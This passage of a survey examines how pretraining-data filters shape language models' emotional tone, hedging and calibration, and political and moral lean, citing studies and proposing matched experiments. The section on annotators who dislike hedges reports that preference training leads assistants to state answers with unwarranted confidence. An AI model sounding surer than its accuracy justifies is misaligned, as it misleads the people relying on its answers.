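They then trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the data. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the easier it was to detect from its activations whether a sentence was toxic. To reduce toxicity, they shifted the activations of 30 attention heads, small components of the model, away from the toxic direction as it generated text. Up to a point, models trained on more 4chan text generated less toxic text after this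 change.

The same may be true of other feelings. If a filter makes grief or tenderness rare, the model's representation of that feeling could be poorly separated from other concepts, and developers would find it harder to strengthen or weaken later. None of these studies tested this, and adding 4chan posts is an extreme change that does not closely resemble loosening a quality filter.

Trhlik and colleagues removed every toxic or hateful sentence from the BabyLM corpus, about 3.4% of the total, and trained a small BERT-like model on the rest. The model showed less stereotyping and performed slightly worse. When they instead removed the same number of harmless sentences at random, performance fell by a similar amount but stereotyping did not fall as much. Removing toxic sentences therefore reduced stereotyping beyond any effect of having less text.

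Trhlik and colleagues also had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. This reduced stereotyping surprisingly little. The harm may come more from the sentences' meaning than from their tone, although the researchers suggest the rewriting model may have added its own biases.

### The missing experiment on tone

None of these experiments changes only a quality or popularity filter and then measures the emotion in the model's writing. Longpre and colleagues came closest, but they measured only toxicity.

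A matched experiment could fill this gap. Researchers would start from one pool of deduplicated English pages and prepare four training sets of equal size:

1. pages that the filter selects
2. pages chosen at random from the pool
3. random pages with the same mix of topics and formats as the filter's selection
4. pages that the filter selects separately among emotional and unemotional pages, so that both remain as common as in the pool

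Comparing the filtered set with the random one measures the filter's total effect. The third set shows how much of that effect comes from the mix of topics and formats, and the fourth shows whether a developer can preserve feeling without losing benchmark performance.

They would train several models on each set, changing only the random seed, and have them continue thousands of prompts. Most prompts should be short and neutral, since the filter should matter most when the prompt doesn't set the tone, but some should be long and emotional. They should then apply all four measures of feeling to the training text and the models' writing, and have human readers check a sample without knowing which model wrote each passage. They should also compare continuations about the same subject separately, because a model that writes more about tides will mention fewer feelings simply because of the subject.

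The result could be expressed as the share of the change in the data that reaches the model's writing:

b = (M_filtered − M_random) / (D_filtered − D_random).

D is the average score of the training text, and M is the average score of the model's writing. If b is 1, the whole change in the training text carries over to the model's writing, as it would for an ideal model that writes without a prompt. If b is 0, the filter changes the training text but not the model's tone. Because high-scoring passages are rare, the share of such passages would be a better measure than average intensity.

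About 1,600 independent continuations per model, which would be easy to generate, are enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five. Training would take most of the computation, because each dataset needs several models to account for chance differences between training runs. Myntti and colleagues needed about 10,750 processor hours for each of their models, so training three models on each of the four datasets would take roughly 129,000 hours.

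Existing models could provide a first answer without new training. Penedo and colleagues trained matched models on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, and someone could generate text with both and score how much feeling it expresses. The models that Myntti and colleagues trained could show whether a model trained only on opinion pieces produces text with more feeling than one trained only on news.

Another option is to continue training an existing model on filtered text. Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2, using about 150,000 documents from either the non-toxic or the toxic part of their web corpus. Doing the same with a quality filter would take little compute, but it might exaggerate the filter's effect, since the text a model is trained on last may influence its writing more than the same text spread throughout pretraining.

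## Certainty: how sure the remaining text sounds

A filter that removes personal writing also removes phrases such as "I think" and "as far as I know". The remaining text may sound more certain, and a model trained on it may too, whether or not the model is right more often.

### Hedging words and confident numbers

A language model expresses certainty in words and also computes a probability for its answer, which readers normally don't see. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

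A language model can hedge even when it gives one answer a very high probability. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Mauritania, and it replies "I think it's Nouakchott". The model generates its reply one token at a time, and it may have begun with "I think" because people on forums often begin that way. After "I think it's", it may have given "Nouakchott" a probability of 0.98.

One answer can't show whether the 0.98 is well calibrated. That takes many questions, as with these three imaginary models:

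| Typical reply | Average probability of the answer | Right answers out of 100 | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it's…" | 0.98 | 98 | Good |
| "It's definitely…" | 0.98 | 70 | Overconfident |
| "It's definitely…" | 0.60 | 60 | Good |

The last model sounds much too sure, but its probabilities are accurate. Removing "I think" from the training text could make the first model sound more certain without changing its probabilities or accuracy.

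If someone asks a model how sure it is and it replies "90%", that number is also expressed certainty, because it is part of the text the model writes. It may differ from the probability the model computed for its answer.

### Counting hedges and boosters

Researchers often measure expressed certainty with word lists. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) counts boosters, such as "clearly", "obviously", "definitely" and "certainly", and hedges, such as "seems", "appears", "perhaps" and "possibly". It then subtracts the number of hedges from the number of boosters and divides the result by the length of the text.

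Here is a 40-word example: "The river flooded eleven houses in January. Perhaps the drains were blocked, but the new car park clearly made it worse. It seems nobody had checked the culvert since 2019, and four families are still living with relatives in town." It has two hedges ("perhaps" and "seems") and one booster ("clearly"). That makes 50 hedges and 25 boosters per thousand words, for a net score of −25.

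It is better to report both counts as well as the net score, because a filter that removed hedges and boosters equally would leave the difference unchanged. Word lists also lead to miscounts, since a word like "appears" expresses no doubt in "the story appears on page four".

A plain statement, with no hedges or boosters, can sound sure. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people questions about little-known capitals, along with the opening words of an AI system's answer. They had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it began with a booster such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it was stated plainly. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

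People may read web pages differently from an AI system's answers. But if they also read plain statements on web pages as confident, a filter can make text sound surer by removing hedges, without adding boosters.

### Why the direction depends on the reference text

Filters could change expressed certainty in either direction, depending on what kind of text they favour:

| Text the filter favours | Personal hedges ("I think") | Impersonal hedges ("may", "suggests") |
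|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | Fewer | Probably fewer |
| Academic papers | Fewer | More |
| Forum answers | More | Unclear |

Encyclopedia editors remove "I think" along with other traces of the writer's own voice. Academic authors also avoid "I think", but by convention they hedge with words like "suggest" and "may". The result of a study that measures certainty by counting hedges could therefore depend on which words it counts. If a filter replaced blogs with research papers, the text would appear more certain if the study counted only personal hedges, and less certain if it counted only impersonal ones.

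The FineWeb-Edu filter probably removes personal hedges, because it favours encyclopedic and academic pages over comments, but its effect on impersonal hedges is hard to guess. The DCLM filter could make the remaining text sound more or less certain, because its reference corpus contains Reddit answers, which may favour "I think", and synthetic assistant answers, which may favour plain statements. Selecting by votes may favour boosters, since popular news on Reddit expressed more certainty than unpopular news.

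For forum answers, there are actual counts. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, searched the part of The Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They counted five hedging phrases and seven boosting ones:

| Occurrences per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| All five hedges | 222 | 436 |
| "I think" | 162 | 303 |
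| All seven boosters | 280 | 104 |
| "I know" | 245 | 69 |
| The other six boosters | 34 | 35 |

Hedges are about twice as common in answers as in questions. Boosters are more common in questions, but only because of "I know", which people asking for help may use to say what they have already understood. The other six boosters are equally common in both.

These counts give a rough estimate of a filter's effect. If a pool of Stack Exchange text is half questions and half answers, and a filter raises the share of answers to 80%, the rate of hedges rises by 19%, from 329 to 393 per million words. The filtered text would sound less sure, even though answers contain more of the information that developers want.

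Some of these phrases do not express certainty or doubt. Zhou and colleagues read samples and found that people often wrote "I'm sure" in questions to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In answers, people often used "I think" to correct someone politely. Of 100 uses of "100%", 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

Indirect evidence also suggests that models associate impersonal text with certainty. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, four models judged who was to blame in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and explained their verdicts. When another model had rewritten the posts in a neutral third person, the explanations sounded more certain. Their net score rose by 0.82 per thousand words, which is one more booster or one fewer hedge in about every twelve explanations of 100 words. Trivial edits to the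 posts had almost no effect. However, the instructions to the models also differed between the original and third-person versions, so the style of the posts may not explain the whole change.

### Fifty markers in a prompt

The Stack Exchange counts were part of an attempt to explain a puzzling result. Zhou and colleagues had added 50 phrases, most of them hedges or boosters, after trivia questions and let language models complete the answer. They expected a confident opening to help or make no difference.

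GPT-3 was less accurate after phrases expressing certainty (boosters) than after phrases expressing doubt (hedges). Averaged over four sets of questions, it was right 40% of the time after boosters and 47% after hedges. On one set, accuracy fell from 63% with no added phrase to 56% after the hedge "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% after the booster "I'm certain it's".

The researchers suggest that models imitate how people use these phrases. If hedges often come before answers and boosters often appear in questions, a hedge is a better sign that an answer will follow. The counts for "I know" fit this explanation, but the counts for "I'm certain" and "I'm sure" fit it much less well, since both phrases are rare in questions and in answers. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the training text would change the effect. The effect was smaller in GPT-4, which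 scored 82% after hedges and 79% after boosters. On the same set, the gap for GPT-3 was nearly eight points.

The experiment also measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to its correct answers. On three of the four sets, this probability was slightly lower after a hedge than after a booster, even though GPT-3 was right more often after hedges.

In a smaller test, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 about 50 examples of when to add a phrase expressing doubt or certainty to its answers. It learned to express doubt with some success, and its answers were right 74% of the time when it did and 83% when it did not. It was less successful with phrases expressing certainty, as its answers were right about 80% of the time with or without one.

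### Whether hedges track a model's confidence

Newer models might use hedges in their own consistent way. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80% confident, a reader could learn to interpret the word, even though people use it differently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, May 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 datasets.

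They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain. To estimate its confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. The value of a hedge is the model's average confidence over all sentences that contain it. If "I think" appears in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its value is 0.75.

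Hedge values from one part of a dataset predicted confidence in the rest with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A hedge's meaning therefore depends partly on the task. The values of different hedges were also close together, so models did not distinguish them sharply.

Most models ranked the markers in a similar order across datasets largely because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a marker. Without it, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models can tell when to hedge, but their choice between "perhaps" and "probably" carries little information. For most purposes, how often a model hedges matters more than which hedges it uses.

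Stated percentages may be no more reliable. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked models from the OLMo family, predecessors of Olmo 3, to answer a question and then state the probability that they were right. For each reply, they searched the training data for ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply to it. They then estimated which documents had more influence on the stated number by comparing how training on each document would change the model with the change that would make the number more likely.

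If a model's stated confidence depended on knowledge of the subject, documents about the question should have had more influence on it. In the pretraining data, these documents had more influence in about 53% of comparisons for two 7-billion-parameter models, but in only 43% for a 13-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Post-training changed these percentages but generally didn't change which kind of document had more influence.

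If this is right, a filter could change the confidence a model expresses by changing how many pages mention confidence, whatever their subject. But the evidence is tentative. The search matched words rather than meaning, so it could miss relevant documents. It also used one index of the Dolma corpus to represent the pretraining data of two generations of OLMo, and that index may not match the data used to train the newer models.

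### FineWeb-Edu and numerical confidence

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on filtering and numerical confidence in *The Magic Correlations*. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. The web text made up 25%, 45% or 65% of the mixture and came from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or RefinedWeb, which has little quality filtering.

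They then tested the models on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks. A model's confidence on a benchmark is the average probability it gave to the answers it chose. Within each group of benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between accuracy and confidence, which is high if a model is more confident on the benchmarks where it does better. The inference benchmarks mostly test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

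| Benchmarks and model size | RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 240 million | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.54 |
| Inference, 1 billion | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Science, 240 million | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Science, 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

In the small models, replacing RefinedWeb with FineWeb-Edu lowered the correlation on inference benchmarks by 0.80, even though accuracy on them rose by five percentage points. Fan and colleagues suggest that educational filtering removes varied language that small models need for good calibration. In the larger models, the correlation was 0.16 higher with FineWeb-Edu than with RefinedWeb, mostly because RefinedWeb's correlation had fallen sharply.

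A high correlation between confidence and accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. A model whose confidence was 30 points too high on every benchmark would still have a correlation of 1.

The result for small models is also fragile, because the inference group contains only four benchmarks, one of which has just 56 questions. The following example uses the real benchmarks with invented scores. Two models have the same confidence everywhere and differ in accuracy only on the smallest benchmark, CB:

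| Benchmark | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy, model A | Accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9,815 | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| RTE | 277 | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| CB | 56 | 62% | 55% | 39% |
| Correlation | | | 0.69 | −0.12 |

Missing nine more questions on CB is enough to produce a drop like the one Fan and colleagues report. If two equally good models made independent errors, their scores would differ by at least nine questions about one time in ten.

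If accuracy and confidence are normally distributed and unrelated, their correlation over four benchmarks is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Two such correlations, if independent, differ by 0.8 or more 36% of the time. This is only a rough guide to the real experiment, which used three mixtures for each web source and the same four benchmarks for every model, so the three mixtures add less evidence than they seem to.

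The mixtures also differed in their code. Those with RefinedWeb used one collection and those with FineWeb-Edu or DCLM used another, so the code could explain part of the difference. It can't explain the gap between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM in the small models (−0.12 against 0.54), though chance could. The science results are more consistent and suggest that the choice of web text has little effect on this correlation in the larger models.

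Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on instructions to see whether its confidence persisted. For each benchmark, they correlated the models' confidence before and after fine-tuning across the nine pretraining mixtures. The correlation averaged 0.66 for the small models and 0.41 for the larger ones, so some of the mixture's effect remained, but less in the larger models. On the inference benchmarks, models whose confidence matched their accuracy better before fine-tuning tended to match it worse afterward, so there is little reason to expect the small models' result for FineWeb-Edu to persist in a finished assistant.

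### Annotators who dislike hedges

Filters may not be the main reason that assistants sound sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. By default, only about 5% of answers contained a hedge or booster. When the researchers asked the models to express their certainty, they used boosters more often than hedges (in 20% of answers against 14%), and only 53% of the answers with boosters were right.

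To find out where this came from, they compared models at different stages of training. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than boosters, but the pattern reversed after training on human preferences. In this kind of training, people choose between pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

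The researchers then examined an open reward model, which gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, openings with boosters 0.82 and openings with hedges −1.86. These responses contained only the opening phrase, such as "I think it's", so complete answers might score differently. In the preference data used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected answers. The annotators seem to have disliked hedges rather than liked boosters, which would favour the plain statements that readers take as confident.

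The difference in the preference data is small, but preference training can amplify it. Pretraining teaches a model to hedge about as often as hedges appear in the text, whereas preference training rewards it for moving further in whichever direction scores better. If annotators modestly dislike hedges, that could therefore affect the model more than a larger change in how often hedges appear in the pretraining text.

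The GPT-3 result suggests that filtering alone does not make a model sound certain. OpenAI had filtered its web text heavily, yet the base model still hedged more often than it expressed certainty. It might have hedged even more without the filter, but Zhou and colleagues had no matching base model trained on unfiltered text for comparison.

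## Political and moral positions in filtered text

A confident tone matters more if the text also favours one side. It is hard to tell whether filters change which side it favours, because three things tend to change together. The *topic* of a page is what it is about, its *stance* is the side it takes, and its *moral framing* is the kind of reason it gives. These sentences about the flood share a topic but differ in the other two:

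| Text | Stance on the car park | Moral framing |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted six to three for the car park. | None | None |
| The council should close it, because families lost their homes. | Against | Care for people who suffer |
| The council should close it, because it broke the planning rules. | Against | Respect for rules |
| The council should keep it, because it promised shopkeepers the spaces. | For | Fairness |

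A filter could let through more pages about local politics without favouring either side of any dispute. It could also keep both sides equally but remove one kind of reason that people give for their positions.

### Quality filters change how much politics there is

Topic is the easiest of the three to label. Wettig and colleagues trained their topic classifier to imitate a large Llama model. On the 86% of pages where Llama was at least 75% confident, the classifier chose the same topic 93.5% of the time. Agreement was 87.1% for the topic it handled worst.

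| Topic (% of text) | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| History | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

Penedo and colleagues found an increase in FineWeb-Edu for history, culture and politics combined. The table suggests that history accounts for most of it, since the share of politics hardly changes. The DCLM filter, however, raises the share of politics by more than half. Both filters also favour essays, editorials and other long non-fiction over news articles, so political text may shift from reporting towards argument, although the figures for these formats cover all topics, not just politics.

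Topic labels don't show what position a page's author takes. A sermon, a comparison of creeds and an attack on the Church all get the same religion label.

### Labelling a page's political side

The easiest way to measure political positions in filtered text is to label whole websites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, used the ratings that Media Bias/Fact Check gives to news outlets. For a wider range of sites, they used a score based on who shares a site's pages on Twitter, from −1 if only registered Democrats do to +1 if only registered Republicans do. Both measures give a football report the same label as an editorial on the same site. The labels also depend on the rater. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) found that GPT-4, given only the addresses of news sites, placed them slightly further left than Media Bias/Fact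 Check did.

Another method compares vocabulary. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) tested whether the language in language models' policy recommendations was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in the US Congress. The method works on text from any source, but it could misjudge a writer who repeats the other side's terms to criticise them.

The most expensive method is to run a language model on each document. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used it in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, the most thorough study so far of political positions in training text. They have since revised the paper.

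### More left-leaning than right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues drew uniform random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the pretraining data of Olmo 3, and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They excluded code and mathematics collections and text that was not in English. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral group includes both centrist pages and pages with no political content.

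| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

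The SFT mix contains example conversations, and the DPO mix contains better and worse answers. Both have less political text than the pretraining data, but theirs is much more lopsided. Common topics in both include stereotypes, harmful requests and respect for others. Some documents counted as left-leaning may therefore be examples that teach an assistant to decline offensive requests.

The samples are large enough that chance has little effect on the ratios, but labelling errors are a bigger concern. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,923 news articles that people had rated for political slant, and on 145 left- or right-leaning documents from Dolma. In the table, precision is the share of the classifier's labels that were right, and recall is the share of the relevant documents it found.

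| Test | Precision, left | Recall, left | Precision, right | Recall, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 83% | 59% | 80% | 75% |
| Dolma documents | 97% | 81% | 85% | 89% |

The classifier misses more left-leaning text than right-leaning text, usually by labeling it neutral. If this were its only error, the true ratio for Dolma 3 would be about 1.9 using its recall on Dolma documents, or 2.3 using its recall on news.

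The opposite error, labelling neutral documents as political, could matter more because about 94% of the sample is neutral. The classifier gave a political label to about 14% of the neutral news articles. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, since it labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. The test on Dolma documents didn't measure that rate because it included no neutral documents. If the rate were 2%, about a third of the documents labelled left or right would actually be neutral. If the classifier had labelled all of these as left, correcting the errors would lower Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 0.9. If the errors were split evenly between left and right, correcting them would raise the ratio.

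Ceron and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't use the classifier's left and right labels. They counted documents from 94 large US news outlets and found that 80% to 86% of the documents, depending on the dataset, came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning by their definition, so the share would have been 79% if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents. This check therefore adds little evidence.

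The labels for specific issues are stronger evidence of a left lean. GPT-5.4 mini labeled whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as environmental protection and limits on migration. In every dataset, more documents took the left-wing side than the right-wing side on all eight. In RefinedWeb, for example, 2,044 documents supported civil rights and protections for minorities, and 641 opposed them. The gap was much narrower for limits on migration, which 234 documents supported and 280 opposed.

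These labels contain errors too. On 200 documents that two people annotated, GPT-5.4 mini's average precision was 78% and its recall was 84%. Its precision was lowest for law and order, at 69%. The two annotators agreed closely on environmental policy (0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement) but only moderately on budget cuts (0.48), so some of the model's apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. The left lean in these datasets is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

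### Dolma 3 and the more filtered Dolmino 3

Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering and curation have a limited effect on the political content of training data. The datasets lean the same way on all eight issues, and their stances have an average correlation of 0.96. This counts against the strong claim that quality filters give training text its political lean. The lightly filtered RefinedWeb has a higher ratio than either Olmo dataset.

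Comparing the datasets is still a poor test of filtering because they also differ in age and sources. The Pile's developers picked its sources by hand and filtered its Common Crawl text for similarity to pages linked on Reddit, although Ceron and colleagues describe the Pile and RefinedWeb as the least curated of the four pretraining datasets. The Pile's ratio of 2.55 could come from the academic papers and books, the Reddit links or the filter.

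Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 are a closer comparison because they come from the same developers. If Dolmino 3 were simply a filtered version of Dolma 3, left-leaning documents would have survived 94% as often as right-leaning ones (1.66 / 1.77). A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but it is small in practice, lowering the left's share of politically leaning documents from 64% to 62%.

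The classifier's lower recall for left-leaning text matters less when comparing the two datasets' ratios. If it misses the same share of left-leaning documents in both datasets, both ratios are too low by the same factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The error would not cancel if the classifier performed differently on the two datasets, as it did on news articles and Dolma documents.

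The main problem is that Dolmino 3's developers did more than filter Dolma 3. They also added question-and-answer text and instruction data, which could have offset an effect of the filter or produced the small difference by itself. The sources also changed a great deal, with documents from the 94 news outlets falling from 1.29% of Dolma 3 to 0.12% of Dolmino 3. Dolma 3 had already been through a quality filter, so even a perfect comparison would show only the effect of further filtering, and most of filtering's effect might come from the first round.

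The comparison therefore shows that a developer can change a dataset considerably while leaving its political balance almost the same. It can't separate the effect of the quality filters from that of the added text, or establish that quality filters in general have no effect on that balance.

A direct test would take fairly little computing time. Wettig and colleagues have released their web corpus with topic labels and scored every page with both the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. Someone could run the political classifier on random samples of the pages each filter keeps and of the whole corpus. If about 6% of the pages lean left or right, 125,000 pages per sample would be enough to detect a 10% change in the left-to-right ratio four times out of five. Ceron and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one processor to label 100,000 documents, so each sample would take a little over a day.

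The test should also compare pages on the same topic. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning and right-leaning documents both discuss the federal government, climate and China. Minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy were more typical of left-leaning documents, while taxation, Christianity and gun laws were more typical of right-leaning ones. A filter that favours religious pages could increase the share of right-leaning text even if it does not select for stance.

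### What the correlation of 0.88 shows

Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances in each dataset with those of models trained on it. They used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party, such as one in favour of free childcare for at least three days a week. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, with varied wording and instructions. For the documents, the score on an issue is

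(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing),

so it runs from −1 to 1, as the models' scores do. Across seven pairs of model and dataset, the average correlation over the eight issues was 0.88. It was 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model and Dolma 3, and 0.96 after training on the SFT mix. For Pythia and the Pile it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

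These correlations are less informative than they look. Support is the left-wing position on four of the issues, such as social welfare, and the right-wing position on the other four, such as free markets. Any dataset or model that leans left on all eight therefore gets positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest. By the document counts that Ceron and colleagues report, a hypothetical model that took the left-wing side with equal strength on every issue would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb. That is slightly higher than the 0.88 for Falcon 2, which developers trained on RefinedWeb.

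The correlation therefore shows that the data and the models lean the same way, but gives little evidence about whether a model leans further left on the issues where its data does. Researchers could test this by reversing the scores for four issues so that a positive number always means left. Law and order has the weakest stance in nearly all the datasets and in most of the models, which is one sign of a closer match.

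The datasets are also too similar to show that a model learned from its own training data in particular. Dolma 3 has a correlation of 0.956 with RefinedWeb, and Olmo 3's base model has a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3. The model's correlation with RefinedWeb must therefore be at least 0.76, even though its developers used a different dataset. The scoring also inflates the correlations between datasets, so their average of 0.96 is weaker evidence than it seems that curation changes little. RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 differ significantly in the strength of their stance on four of the eight issues.

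With only eight issues, one or two can change a correlation considerably. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that changing the data would change the models. Showing this would require training experiments.

### An unfiltered web would not be neutral

People who write a lot online are not a random sample of the public, so the unfiltered web is not a neutral baseline for measuring bias. If a population were evenly divided between left and right, and its left-leaning members wrote 1.77 times as many pages as its right-leaning members, a perfect copy of their web would have the same left-to-right ratio as Dolma 3.

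Website owners also decide what crawlers may collect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets in 2025 and found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Across a wider range of sites, those with politically mixed audiences blocked Common Crawl's crawler more often than those with partisan audiences. In 2022, before most owners began to block AI crawlers, the two groups blocked Common Crawl's about equally often.

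Over the same period, the share of FineWeb tokens from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused this, and partisan sites may have published more. If blocking did contribute, it changed the political mix of the text before developers applied any quality filter.

The choice of measure also affects which side seems to dominate. Strongly partisan right-wing content was slightly more common than strongly partisan left-wing content in FineWeb's 2025 text (24.8% against 22.4%), based on Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, but Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset they studied. Both results can be true because the first counts only text from strongly partisan outlets, while the second counts documents from any source that lean even slightly left or right.

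A developer who wanted a neutral dataset would first have to choose a standard:

| Standard | What a neutral dataset would contain | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | As many left-leaning as right-leaning documents | The centre differs between countries |
| Public opinion | Each view in proportion to its support in polls | Majorities can be wrong about facts |
| Party language | Text equally close to both main parties | Many views belong to neither party |

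The problem of defining the centre affects Ceron and colleagues' own study. Their instructions to the classifier define left and right by the views of Democrats and Republicans, but the statements they use to test models come from Europe, where many conservative parties support public healthcare. OpinionQA, a tool described in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, uses public opinion as its standard and compares models' answers with polls. Ceron and colleagues consider full neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion equal room would mean including praise of Nazism. They recommend that developers document the political content of their data instead of trying to balance it.

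Tests of finished models have the same difficulty. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with a series of propositions. All eight scored as left-wing on economics and libertarian on social questions. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), their economic scores ranged from −0.57 to −0.92. But a score of zero only means that a model agrees equally with the left-wing and right-wing propositions that the test's writers happened to choose. Scores can also change with the language of the test. GPT-4.1 mini's economic score moved 0.49 to the right when the questions were in Czech. Other researchers have criticised the test because results change with the wording and because a forced choice may not reflect how a model normally answers.

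A political lean in the data proves neither that the data is distorted nor that it is accurate. Some left-leaning documents are factually correct, as when they say that burning fossil fuels warms the climate, and the evidence for that claim doesn't depend on how many web pages agree with it. Many other disputes, such as how much to spend on welfare, depend partly on people's values, so counting documents can't settle them. To find out whether a filter improves accuracy, researchers have to check factual claims separately from political stance.

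### Moral values and culture

Researchers often describe moral framing with Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. In the United States, liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presented models with short moral scenarios and found that, compared with people, most models valued care and fairness more strongly relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

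Filters could contribute to this pattern, but no published study seems to have measured moral foundations, or religious and cultural outlook, before and after a quality filter or in matched models trained on differently filtered text. The closest available figures are the shares of religious pages that Wettig and colleagues report, which cover only topic. The direction of any effect is also hard to guess from these figures. The FineWeb-Edu filter increases the share of religious text, in which concerns about sanctity are probably common, but it cuts pages about family, friends and community by almost three quarters, and those may often express care and loyalty.

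Some evidence suggests that pretraining may be a source of a model's moral judgements. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a separate direction for each of five moral foundations in the internal activations of base models. Post-training strengthened some of these directions and weakened others, but did not create them. This shows that base models can distinguish appeals to authority from appeals to fairness, but not that they favour either. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of an Olmo 2 model for text that matched its moral reasoning. Most matches came from pretraining, mainly from web pages, though the share from later training stages was higher for other languages than for English. However, text that matches the wording of a judgement is not necessarily its source.

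The two closest experiments with filters did not test how selecting text by popularity or quality affects a model's political and moral positions. *FineVision* (2025) cites a study in which keeping only the English examples in a large collection of captioned images made models worse at understanding other cultures but improved their scores on Western-centred tests. That filter selected by language, and it affected the models' knowledge rather than their values. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic text about AI behaving well to the pretraining data. Removing other discussions of AI as well made little further difference to the models' scores on personality tests. That filter selected text by topic, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of selecting it by quality.

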